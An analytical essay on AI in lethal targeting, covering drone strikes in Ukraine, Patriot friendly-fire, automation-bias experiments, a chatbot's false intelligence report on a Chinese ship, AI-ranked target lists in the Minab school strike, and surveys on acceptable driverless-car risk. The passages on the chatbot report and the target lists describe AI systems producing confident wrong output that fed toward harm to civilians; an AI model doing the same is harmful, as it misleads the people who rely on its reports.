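The International Committee of the Red Cross calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention (Outlook India, 2026). Many of the AI drones in Ukraine don't meet this definition because a pilot picks the target on a screen. The software then locks on to it and flies the drone the last stretch, so jamming the drone's radio no longer protects the target. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* puts that stretch at a few hundred metres, while CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*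 describes locking on from up to two kilometres away. The pilot makes the moral judgment before the software takes over, but that judgment can be out of date by the time the drone strikes. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes over a minute to fly two kilometres, which is long enough for a soldier to surrender.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone, which looks like a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It failed to clear a block of flats, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The Insider names the three people killed as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

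In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) investigated the strike for the *New York Times*. Ukrainian officers and drone experts told Kramer that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it got close, its software chose what to hit, most likely the propane tanks. The drone had no antenna, so nobody could have called it back.

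Some of this has support from outside Ukraine. Officials showed reporters the remains of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the small computers inside were its Jetson Orin, a consumer product that costs a few hundred dollars. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Russia has not publicly confirmed that this drone chose its own target.

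The missing antenna does not prove that a drone selects its own targets. A drone that follows a programmed route to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna, and neither does one that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable. The computer doesn't prove it either, because drones also use such computers to navigate. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes Ukrainian drones that find their position by comparing the roads and rivers below them with stored satellite images. The Russian computers held terrain images for the same purpose.

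Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), told Kramer that the Nvidia module was the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The drone's code seems to be better evidence. Its computer was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials say the code showed what kinds of objects the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. Their account comes from one side in the war, but it fits the other evidence and is probably right.

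If so, people made most of the decisions that matter morally. They chose the petrol station and the time of the attack, and trained the software to look for propane tanks. A petrol station that serves the public is normally a civilian object, though it can become a lawful target if an army depends on its fuel. Local air defence officials say Russia has been aiming its autonomous drones at pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. Nobody outside Russia seems to know why. Perhaps propane tanks make an easy test because they look much alike.

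The software's task was to find a tank. It may have detected one before the drone hit the wall, or the drone may have crashed too soon. Nothing suggests that the software misidentified a student as a soldier, since it was apparently searching only for tanks.

A flight error then killed three people. Human pilots also crash into buildings, so the accident is weak evidence about machine judgment. The missing operator may still have mattered. A pilot watching the video could have steered around the flats, or, if they cared about the people below, turned away on seeing them.

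Better recognition would not have saved anyone, so the strike was not simply a false positive. Better flying would have taken the drone to a propane tank at a petrol station, where the explosion might have killed more people. Kramer cites some experts who argue that armies should be required to put AI in their weapons, because an ordinary shell cannot detect what it will hit. Their argument works only if the software can also recognise reasons not to strike, since software that looks only for propane tanks just makes a drone better at hitting them. Arkin's ethical governor at least searched for a way to spare bystanders.

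### Ten drones in "Terminator mode"

In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told *New Scientist* that the company's drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier with no human direction. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes ten quadcopters flying towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that people later inspected the area with piloted drones and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Kokhanovskyy says the company has not repeated the trial.

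Kokhanovskyy, quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, said that there was no connection to the drones at all and no video. Their users sent them out to attack without supervision, which is different from a drone falling back on a stored rule when its radio fails. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* makes it sound as if the drones had lost contact during the mission, because it says that they "were cut off from their communications link".

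The claim has been reported with more certainty as it has been repeated. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated it as unconfirmed in August, but Tom's Hardware reported the killings as fact in its article on the Zaporizhzhia strike. The public account comes from one manufacturer, which benefits if armies believe the drones work.

Even if the claim is true, it reveals little about machine judgment. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. A drone with that instruction does not distinguish combatants from civilians and cannot accept a surrender. Whoever chose the area had decided in advance that everyone in it was a lawful target, as a commander might with a stretch of sea. That decision may have been nearly right so close to the front, if the civilians had left. But wounded and surrendering soldiers are found there too,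 and the truck might have been carrying casualties. Drones that inspect the area afterwards can find bodies but can't show whether any of the dead were trying to surrender.

The result is also weak evidence of how well the drones worked. If one drone hit each soldier and one hit the truck, seven drones are unaccounted for. They may have found nothing to attack, or hit things that nobody noticed later.

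Other reports suggest that there have been more such cases. Russia has used another drone, the V2U, in combat since February 2025. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian analysts found no parts for communicating with an operator in the V2Us they examined, and that the drones appeared to select targets independently. Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone expert quoted in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), says V2Us attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026.

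Ukraine has also tested autonomous drones, against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Digital Trends reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister until shortly before he spoke to the *Times*, said the tests killed no civilians. He may be right, but Ukraine does not control Crimea and could not easily send anyone to check.

### Friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

The Patriot shootdowns in the Iraq war are much better documented, because the weapon and its victims were on the same side and both governments investigated. A crew supervised the Patriot, so it was not autonomous, but its software classified targets and made two fatal errors.

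On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado returning from Iraq had just begun its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, because its flight path met the computer's criteria. The aircraft also did not answer the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They followed their rules and fired, killing both men on board the Tornado.

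In the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board wanted narrower criteria, based on the known missile threat from Iraq. Broad criteria make it less likely that a missile gets through, but they also match more aircraft, and friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

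Several protections failed together. The Tornado's equipment for answering identification queries had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query. Its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace and relied on a radio relay through another battery. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

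The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation as one of the causes, but the word there means that the battery was working largely apart from its headquarters. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports on a US Army briefing that urges commanders to avoid "autonomous fire units", probably in the same sense, and recommends operating the system manually.

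After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before anything fired. Hawley, a psychologist who led the US Army's later work on the vigilance of Patriot crews, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this safeguard failed. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F-18 instead, and destroyed it.

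The Defense Science Board says more simply that the system had classified an aircraft as a ballistic missile. If Hawley is right, the software was reacting to a false signal when the battery fired and had not classified the F-18. Both accounts start with a recognition error. In Hawley's version, the error then led to a launch because a person misunderstood the machine's settings.

Hawley traces part of the problem to the automatic mode's engagement logic, which was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where the air is more crowded and tracks are easier to confuse. Rules that had suited Safeguard became dangerous there, even without any enemy deception.

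In the same war, the crew of an American aircraft made the opposite mistake and fired on a Patriot battery they believed was an enemy missile system.

### How well target recognition works in the field

Nobody seems to have published a field error rate for the target-recognition software in these drones. Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, says the technology still makes a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). Bondar also thinks autonomous drones fall short of their promise, as Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy* reports. These opinions are informed, but neither includes a number that a designer could compare with a decision threshold.

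Any such number would also depend on what the enemy does. In Zaporizhzhia, people have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. It is not clear whether this works. If it does, the drones will miss more tanks, but their software might also select something that looks a little like a tank instead. The city has also put up about 240 miles of netting, which can stop a drone regardless of what its software has recognised.

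Decoys cause the opposite error, a false positive. A drone that attacks a plywood tank harms nobody unless someone is standing nearby. A weapon that scored 99% on clear pictures of real vehicles could do much worse against an army that paints and covers its vehicles and builds decoys. Its accuracy could also fall within weeks of the score's publication as the other side learned what fooled the software. Retraining would help until the other side changed its methods again.

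Software that recognises only "person" or "military truck" could identify every object correctly and still attack a man with his hands up in surrender or a truck full of wounded soldiers. These attacks would not lower its recognition score.

### Why strike reports cannot give an error rate

The rate at which a weapon makes wrongful attacks is the number of wrongful attacks divided by the number of all attacks, and armies keep the total secret. Suppose the strike in Zaporizhzhia was the only wrongful attack by a drone of its kind. The rate would be one in 30 if Russia had launched 30 of these drones, and one in 3,000 if it had launched 3,000. Ukrainian officials say that the drones came in waves and that the tests began in May, but these details are not enough to show which number is right.

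The attacks outsiders hear about are not a fair sample either. Investigators learn most from drones that fail to explode, because a drone that works as intended destroys much of the evidence, including the computer. Deaths in a city are also easier to document than deaths in a trench.

The dead can be hard to classify, because a man in ordinary clothes may have been fighting and a man in uniform may have been trying to surrender. Each side also has a reason to describe the dead in its own favor. The three people killed in Zaporizhzhia were clearly civilians, but even their deaths are hard to count as recognition errors, since the drone was aiming at something else and missed.

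Strike reports leave out the data needed to calculate two other rates that matter for setting a threshold. The false-positive rate depends on how many harmless people and objects the weapon passed without attacking, but nobody records it when a drone flies over a farmer and correctly leaves him alone. A weapon that kills one farmer after sparing ten would produce the same news story as a weapon that kills one after sparing 10,000. The false-negative rate depends on how many targets the weapon missed, but a gun crew that a drone overlooked may never know the drone was there.

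Investigators could calculate an error rate for the Patriot because they knew about both the missiles it engaged and the friendly aircraft it hit. But the sample was small, with two errors in 11 engagements. If the engagements were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2% to 52%, and it would apply only to conditions like those in Iraq that month.

An army could get better evidence without letting the software fire at anyone. It could run the software on piloted drones, record what it would have attacked, and compare this with what the pilots chose to attack. The records would include the farmers the software would have spared and the gun crews it would have missed. But the comparison would only measure how often the software agrees with the pilots, who also make mistakes.

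## How well people judge when they are in control

People who object to weapons without operators usually assume that an operator would judge better. Nobody knows how often soldiers are right about whom to shoot, although we do know how often human drivers crash.

### Arkin's case against soldiers

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, doesn't ask for a perfect weapon. It only has to obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers, who decide while frightened, angry or short of sleep. One of Arkin's friends, a lieutenant in Vietnam, said that his unit shot at anything that moved in free-fire zones, where troops needed no further permission to fire. Arkin is convinced that robots can do better than that, according to Anderson (2010), in *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?*

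A robot would not panic or want revenge. Arkin also points out that a robot has no inherent right to self-defence, so it could approach an unknown car and wait, where a soldier might fire out of fear. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner add in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that machines could draw on more sensors and viewpoints than any soldier can take in.

Self-defence matters because it lowers the decision threshold for firing. Suppose a soldier alone at a checkpoint considers his own death as bad as killing an innocent driver. He will fire once he thinks an attack is more likely than not. If the army values a robot at a hundredth of a life, the robot's threshold is 99%. But a teleoperated robot has the same advantage, because its operator is out of danger. This part of Arkin's argument supports moving soldiers away from the checkpoint, which an army can do while keeping a human operator,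 unless the radio link is unreliable.

Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a survey by the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team, which questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq in 2006.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| All noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| All noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture is acceptable to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
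| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |
| Had hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 4% | 7% |

Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely as others to report mistreating noncombatants. That fits Arkin's view that emotion clouds judgment, although the angry soldiers may also have had harder tours.

These answers are alarming, but most of them describe attitudes, which don't give an error rate. A soldier who thinks civilians deserve no respect may still hold fire because of his training or the fear of a court martial. The last row covers actions, but it gives only the share of people who had ever done them, not how often. If 1,000 soldiers each met 500 civilians, and 40 of the soldiers each kicked one, that would be one kick in 12,500 encounters. The true rate could be much higher, since some soldiers would have done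 it repeatedly and others would not have admitted it. To show that a machine does better, Arkin would need the number of wrongful shootings per encounter for both soldiers and machines.

The survey also reveals little about honest mistakes, in which a soldier who wants to obey the law shoots the wrong person.

### Push-ups on a hilltop

In August 2007, a pilot in a trailer outside Las Vegas was flying an armed Reaper drone over eastern Afghanistan when he saw four men on a hilltop. It was two in the morning in Afghanistan, an American raiding party was due nearby within hours, and nobody had reported friendly troops on the hill. The pilot's commander, Colonel David Sullivan, came in to look, and everyone agreed that the men were insurgents. Sullivan ordered the ten-minute launch sequence for a missile.

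Then he noticed that two of the men were doing sit-ups and push-ups. He had watched small groups of Taliban for years and had never known them to exercise. Commanders on the ground asked their units to check once more, and on the video one of the figures picked up a phone. With minutes to spare, Sullivan stopped the strike on the men, who were American soldiers.

A small clue can be enough to overturn a confident judgment. Suppose the crew were 95% sure that the men were insurgents, and that American soldiers would exercise on such a hilltop one night in 20 but insurgents one night in 1,000. After seeing the push-ups, the crew should have been about 28% sure that the men were insurgents.

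The video showed the push-ups, so a machine could have used them. Today's AI systems can recognise exercise, at least in a clear picture, but targeting software that detects only people and weapons would miss it. A language model might identify the exercise as relevant if the program describing the scene had included it.

The rest of the information came from the units on the ground. An autonomous drone could also have requested it from them by radio, but if its radio had been jammed, it would have needed a rule to hold fire.

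The story reflects well on human judgment, but people also made the original mistake. The pilot and the others in the trailer had agreed on the wrong answer, and one of them had doubts only after the countdown had started. If nobody had noticed the push-ups, Sullivan would not have had this story to tell, so accounts like this can't show how often people catch their errors.

### Rangers under fire

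*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a mistaken decision to fire. In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, twenty hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages suggested that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one with a bullet and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

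Ramos had three sources that agreed, but they may not have been independent. The snipers may have seen what the intercepts led them to expect, and the gunners may have seen what the snipers led them to expect. If each source was right 80% of the time and the figures were equally likely beforehand to be friends or enemies, three independent reports that they were enemies would be right with 98% probability. If the sources influenced one another in this way, the three reports were worth little more than one, and the probability would be nearer 80%. A machine given the same reports would have made the same mistake if its designers had treated them as independent.

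Ramos thinks AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. The most useful fact would probably have been the position of every American on the ridge. Software could compare a target with a list of friendly positions faster than a tired lieutenant, but this would help only if the list was right. The Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, for example, had equipment to identify it as friendly, but the equipment failed.

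Even so, Ramos wants a person to make the final decision in close combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he argues that software only computes probabilities, while a soldier works out what the child intends. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or at high altitude. His story supports using machines to inform soldiers more than it supports leaving the decision to soldiers, because an experienced leader with elite troops used the judgment Ramos wants to preserve and got it wrong.

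Neither Sullivan nor Ramos acted out of hatred or a wish for revenge. Sullivan was safe and had ten minutes, while Ramos believed the enemy was closing in. Fear and exhaustion may have affected Ramos's decision, but he blames neither and says he trusted his men.

Arkin's argument fits the USS Vincennes better. In 1988, this American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. Five years earlier, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had rightly overruled a computer that reported an American missile launch. People in control of such systems therefore need to be able to tell when the machine is wrong, and researchers have tested how well they can.

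### Following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulated drone missions. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each one for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that a mistake could kill children. The robot said that it could be wrong, but not that its opinions were random.

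| | First experiment (135 people) | Second experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed with people, which it did half the time, they almost always kept their answers. Accuracy across all trials therefore fell to about 63% in the first experiment and 53% in the second, the latter barely better than chance. People were less willing to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so they showed some reluctance to kill.

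Following the robot could be reasonable. Someone who is 65% accurate should defer to a partner who is 90% accurate, and participants in the second experiment rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Their mistake was to assume it was competent without evidence, and the experiment gave them no feedback that could have corrected them. The participants were also not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures.

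Training may help. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, ten or seven seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets then received advice, right or wrong at random, from an AI system or a human analyst. They changed their answers a little over half as often as 702 young members of the public who had done the same task. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when testing was described as still under way, but this made almost no difference to the public.

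That is encouraging, since an adviser's test record is a good reason to trust it. But the cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%. The public were close to guessing, so they had less to lose by taking advice. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. We therefore can't credit the cadets' lower switching rate entirely to military training. The cadets also took the survey in a quiet classroom, so it doesn't test how officers would respond in battle.

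Greater accuracy can make the problem worse. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. An approver who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row has little reason to study the next one closely.

Wrong approvals can have causes other than automation bias. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reports by the Israeli magazine *+972* that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas members in Gaza, although it was wrong up to 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of soldiers having only seconds to decide were probably mistaken, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. If they are right, commanders accepted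 a low threshold in advance, and more attentive approvers would not have changed it.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report had linked its cargo to a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

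Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered details of the ship's cargo into a chatbot. The chatbot combined them with public information and secret signals intelligence, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and found the error.

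The chatbot misidentified the cargo, but the report's formatting may have done as much damage. Officers are used to trusting reports in that format, and apparently nothing in this one made them doubt how the analyst had identified the cargo. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, says bad analysts have always hidden their uncertainty, but AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

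People did catch the mistake, so the case also supports human control. An autonomous system acting on the same report would have needed its own reason to check it. But the check came very late, and nobody has explained what prompted it. One source told CNN that similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. The sources are anonymous and the Pentagon did not comment, so we can't tell how many such reports went unchecked.

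### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Analysts identified fragments as parts of an American Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

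The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's investigation. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the main US targeting database still listed it as military. Walls separated the school from the compound by about 2017, and commercial satellite images from 2018 showed a football field and painted buildings. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because it was made in a tool that wasn't connected to the targeting database. The *New York Times* reported that the people choosing targets used images about seven years old that did not show the school, which is hard to reconcile with the 2018 images.

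AI's part is less clear. Planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and to generate and rank targets. Anthropic's Claude, which was part of the system, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Work that had once taken staff hours now took minutes. As The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out, nothing published establishes that the software chose the school by itself, and people kept the final authority over what to attack.

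Officials told Bloomberg that some staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, while Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault (Hindustan Times, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). If the officials are right, this was a form of automation bias in which people take the lack of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that no one from the teams that work to reduce civilian harm, whose staff had been cut, had reviewed the site.

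These details come mostly from unnamed officials. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would not publish its investigation before the elections of 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Semafor's earlier headline, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, seems too simple given the later reports. People let the database go out of date, but the software helped them work through it too fast to notice.

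A machine could have helped prevent the strike by comparing each target with recent images or public maps. Palantir has since added a tool that looks for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. Such a tool makes people recheck a target instead of moving on to the next one, which is what a ranked list mainly encourages.

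### Which person should the machine have to beat?

A machine should be compared with the people it would replace. A sentry robot would replace a tired soldier who is afraid of dying, so Arkin's comparison is reasonable in that case, provided the army also considers a teleoperated gun. A drone that chooses its own targets would replace people like Sullivan's crew, who had a video feed, ten minutes to decide and someone to consult.

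Trained analysts do better than machines in the published figures. Military Times cites data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time. The software has probably improved since, and these figures cover only the recognition step. People and machines can also do well together. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit of 20 people using Maven performed as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war.

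Software acting alone can match human oversight most easily when the human approver is hurried. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 20 of them are wrong. With nobody checking, all 20 errors go through. A hurried approver who catches one error in ten still lets 18 through, so the check adds little. A rested expert with separate information who catches three in four lets five through. To match the expert's result without anyone checking, the software would have to cut its error rate from 2% to 0.5%.

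Commanders decide how many targets to strike in a day and how many people check them, so an army that compares its machine with a hurried approver also makes the machine look better by having created the hurry. It is fairest to compare the machine with the best human arrangement that the situation allows, working from the same information. When a missile is incoming, that may be one frightened person with a minute to decide. The school in Minab had been visible from space for years, so there was time for a rested expert to check a recent photograph, and the machine should be compared with that expert.

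## What error the public, companies and governments accept

A machine that judges as well as the best available person may still make more mistakes than people will accept, so somebody has to set a limit. The public, companies and governments have taken positions on driverless cars or weapons, but few have given the limit as a number. Most of the numbers come from surveys about cars.

### How much safer people want driverless cars to be

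*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) surveyed 1,745 Americans. About half of them said how much safer than the average human driver a driverless taxi would have to be before they would ride in it. They answered on a slider from 0% (the same accident rate as the average driver) to 100% (no accidents). Only 11% would accept a car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

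The other half answered the same question about a human driver working for a ride-sharing company. When the driver was 75% or 90% safer than average, more people would ride with a human than with a machine. In a later experiment with 1,925 online workers, people on average wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a driverless car to be safer than 79%.

People's opinion of their own driving explains part of this demand. The median respondent in the first survey thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. A belief like this can be true of most drivers, because a few bad drivers can raise the average number of crashes a lot. If nine drivers in ten had one crash each and the tenth had 11, the average would be two, and nine in ten would be twice as safe as average. But in a second survey, of 896 people, half of the respondents claimed to be safer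 than at least 76% of drivers, which only about a quarter of drivers can be. After the researchers told them about this bias, people rated their own driving lower and asked less of human drivers, but hardly changed what they asked of driverless cars.

The second survey's wording was confusing because it explained "50% safer" as half the chance of dying in a crash, but people answered with the share of drivers the car should outperform. These two measures can be very different. In the invented example, a car that had 1.5 crashes would be 25% safer than average but safer than only one driver in ten.

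Surveys in China and South Korea suggest that people want driverless cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Researchers inferred this from the risks people said they would accept. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 549 South Koreans how acceptable they found various risks, such as one person in 10,000 dying in road crashes each year. Some people answered for human-driven cars and others for driverless ones. The researchers fitted a curve to each group's answers and compared the risks that the same share of each group would accept. Half of the group asked about human-driven cars accepted about ten deaths a year per million people, while half of the group asked about driverless cars accepted only 2.2. The Chinese figures were 2.1 and 0.5, based on an earlier survey of 499 people by Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), *How Safe Is Safe Enough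 for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*

A different test by the same team supported the ratio. The team told 120 young South Koreans that a driverless taxi was five times as safe as the average human driver. The participants were about as willing to ride in it as an earlier group had been to ride with an average human taxi driver, though they were still more afraid.

The absolute numbers are much harder to believe. Road crashes in South Korea killed about 85 people per million each year, more than eight times the rate that half of the respondents said they would accept from human drivers. In China the actual rate was about 90 times the acceptable one. People in both countries still travel by road, so they evidently tolerate in practice a risk that they call unacceptable in a questionnaire. The interviewers also recruited people in places like parks and shopping centres, so the samples do not represent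 either country.

Meeting a stated demand does not guarantee acceptance either. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which makes them five to six times as safe by that measure. The South Koreans had implicitly asked for cars four times as safe for injuries, and the Chinese for 2.4 times. Yet when YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) asked 1,112 American adults in May which is currently safer to ride in, 65% chose "a car driven by an average person" and 7% chose a driverless car. Most respondents said their town had no driverless taxis, and they may not know the crash figures or may not believe them.

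Riding in a driverless car might make people more comfortable with them. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* reports that 71% of 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026 said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in one. Among those who had ridden in one, 40% were very or extremely comfortable with it, compared with 5% of everyone else. But nervous people are less likely to take a ride, so the rides may not have caused the whole difference.

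Dissatisfaction with human drivers doesn't seem to make people view AI drivers much more favorably. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (Rafe and Das, 2026) reports that 49% of Americans think people near them drive less safely than five years ago. Those who worried more about local driving rated AI drivers slightly higher, other things being equal, but they were also warier of AI in general, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

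Shariff and colleagues cite a projection by the research organisation RAND that allowing driverless cars on the roads once they are 10% safer than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. The projection assumes that people would use the cars, though the survey answers give some reason to doubt this.

It also matters whom the surveys ask. A nervous passenger can take another taxi, but a pedestrian can't choose which cars are on the road. When YouGov asked about pedestrians at a crossing, 61% thought a human-driven car was safer for them. For a weapon, the equivalent survey would ask the farmers and shepherds who live where an army plans to use it, and an army seems unlikely to do that.

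### Blame for the same choice

If people react more strongly to a machine's mistake than to the same mistake by a person, whoever deploys the machine has a reason to hold it to a higher standard. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), 195 undergraduates read about a runaway trolley about to kill five people. Either a railway worker or an AI program could switch it to a side track, where it would kill one person instead. On average, the students gave the program 44 out of 100 points of blame and the worker 32. Whether the trolley had been switched made no clear difference.

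The gap did not appear in every case. When the only way to stop the trolley was to push someone off a footbridge, 194 other students blamed the program and the human about equally, and based their judgments mainly on whether the program or human had pushed someone. In a third group of 236 students, who judged both dilemmas, the gap in the side-track case shrank to less than four points. The description may have contributed to the original gap, because switching tracks sounds like a railway worker's job and the students may have wondered why a program was doing it.

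Other experiments have had mixed results. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites earlier studies in which people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for accidents, but were less outraged by an AI system that discriminated than by a person who did. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) looked at cars that share control with a driver, and found that people blamed the machine less than the human when either failed to step in. People's reactions seem to depend more on the kind of case than on any general hostility to machines.

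People may object to a machine making the choice at all. Dong, You and Li (2025), in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, ran two experiments with 254 and 269 people, one about sacrificing a pedestrian and one about sacrificing the driver. In both, participants preferred that a human driver make the decision. A lower crash rate would not necessarily change that preference, because the crash in these dilemmas is unavoidable whether a human or a machine is driving.

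A machine can also make it easier for people to escape blame. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers could rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. A commander who expects a strike to go wrong would therefore have an extra reason to send an autonomous weapon, regardless of its accuracy.

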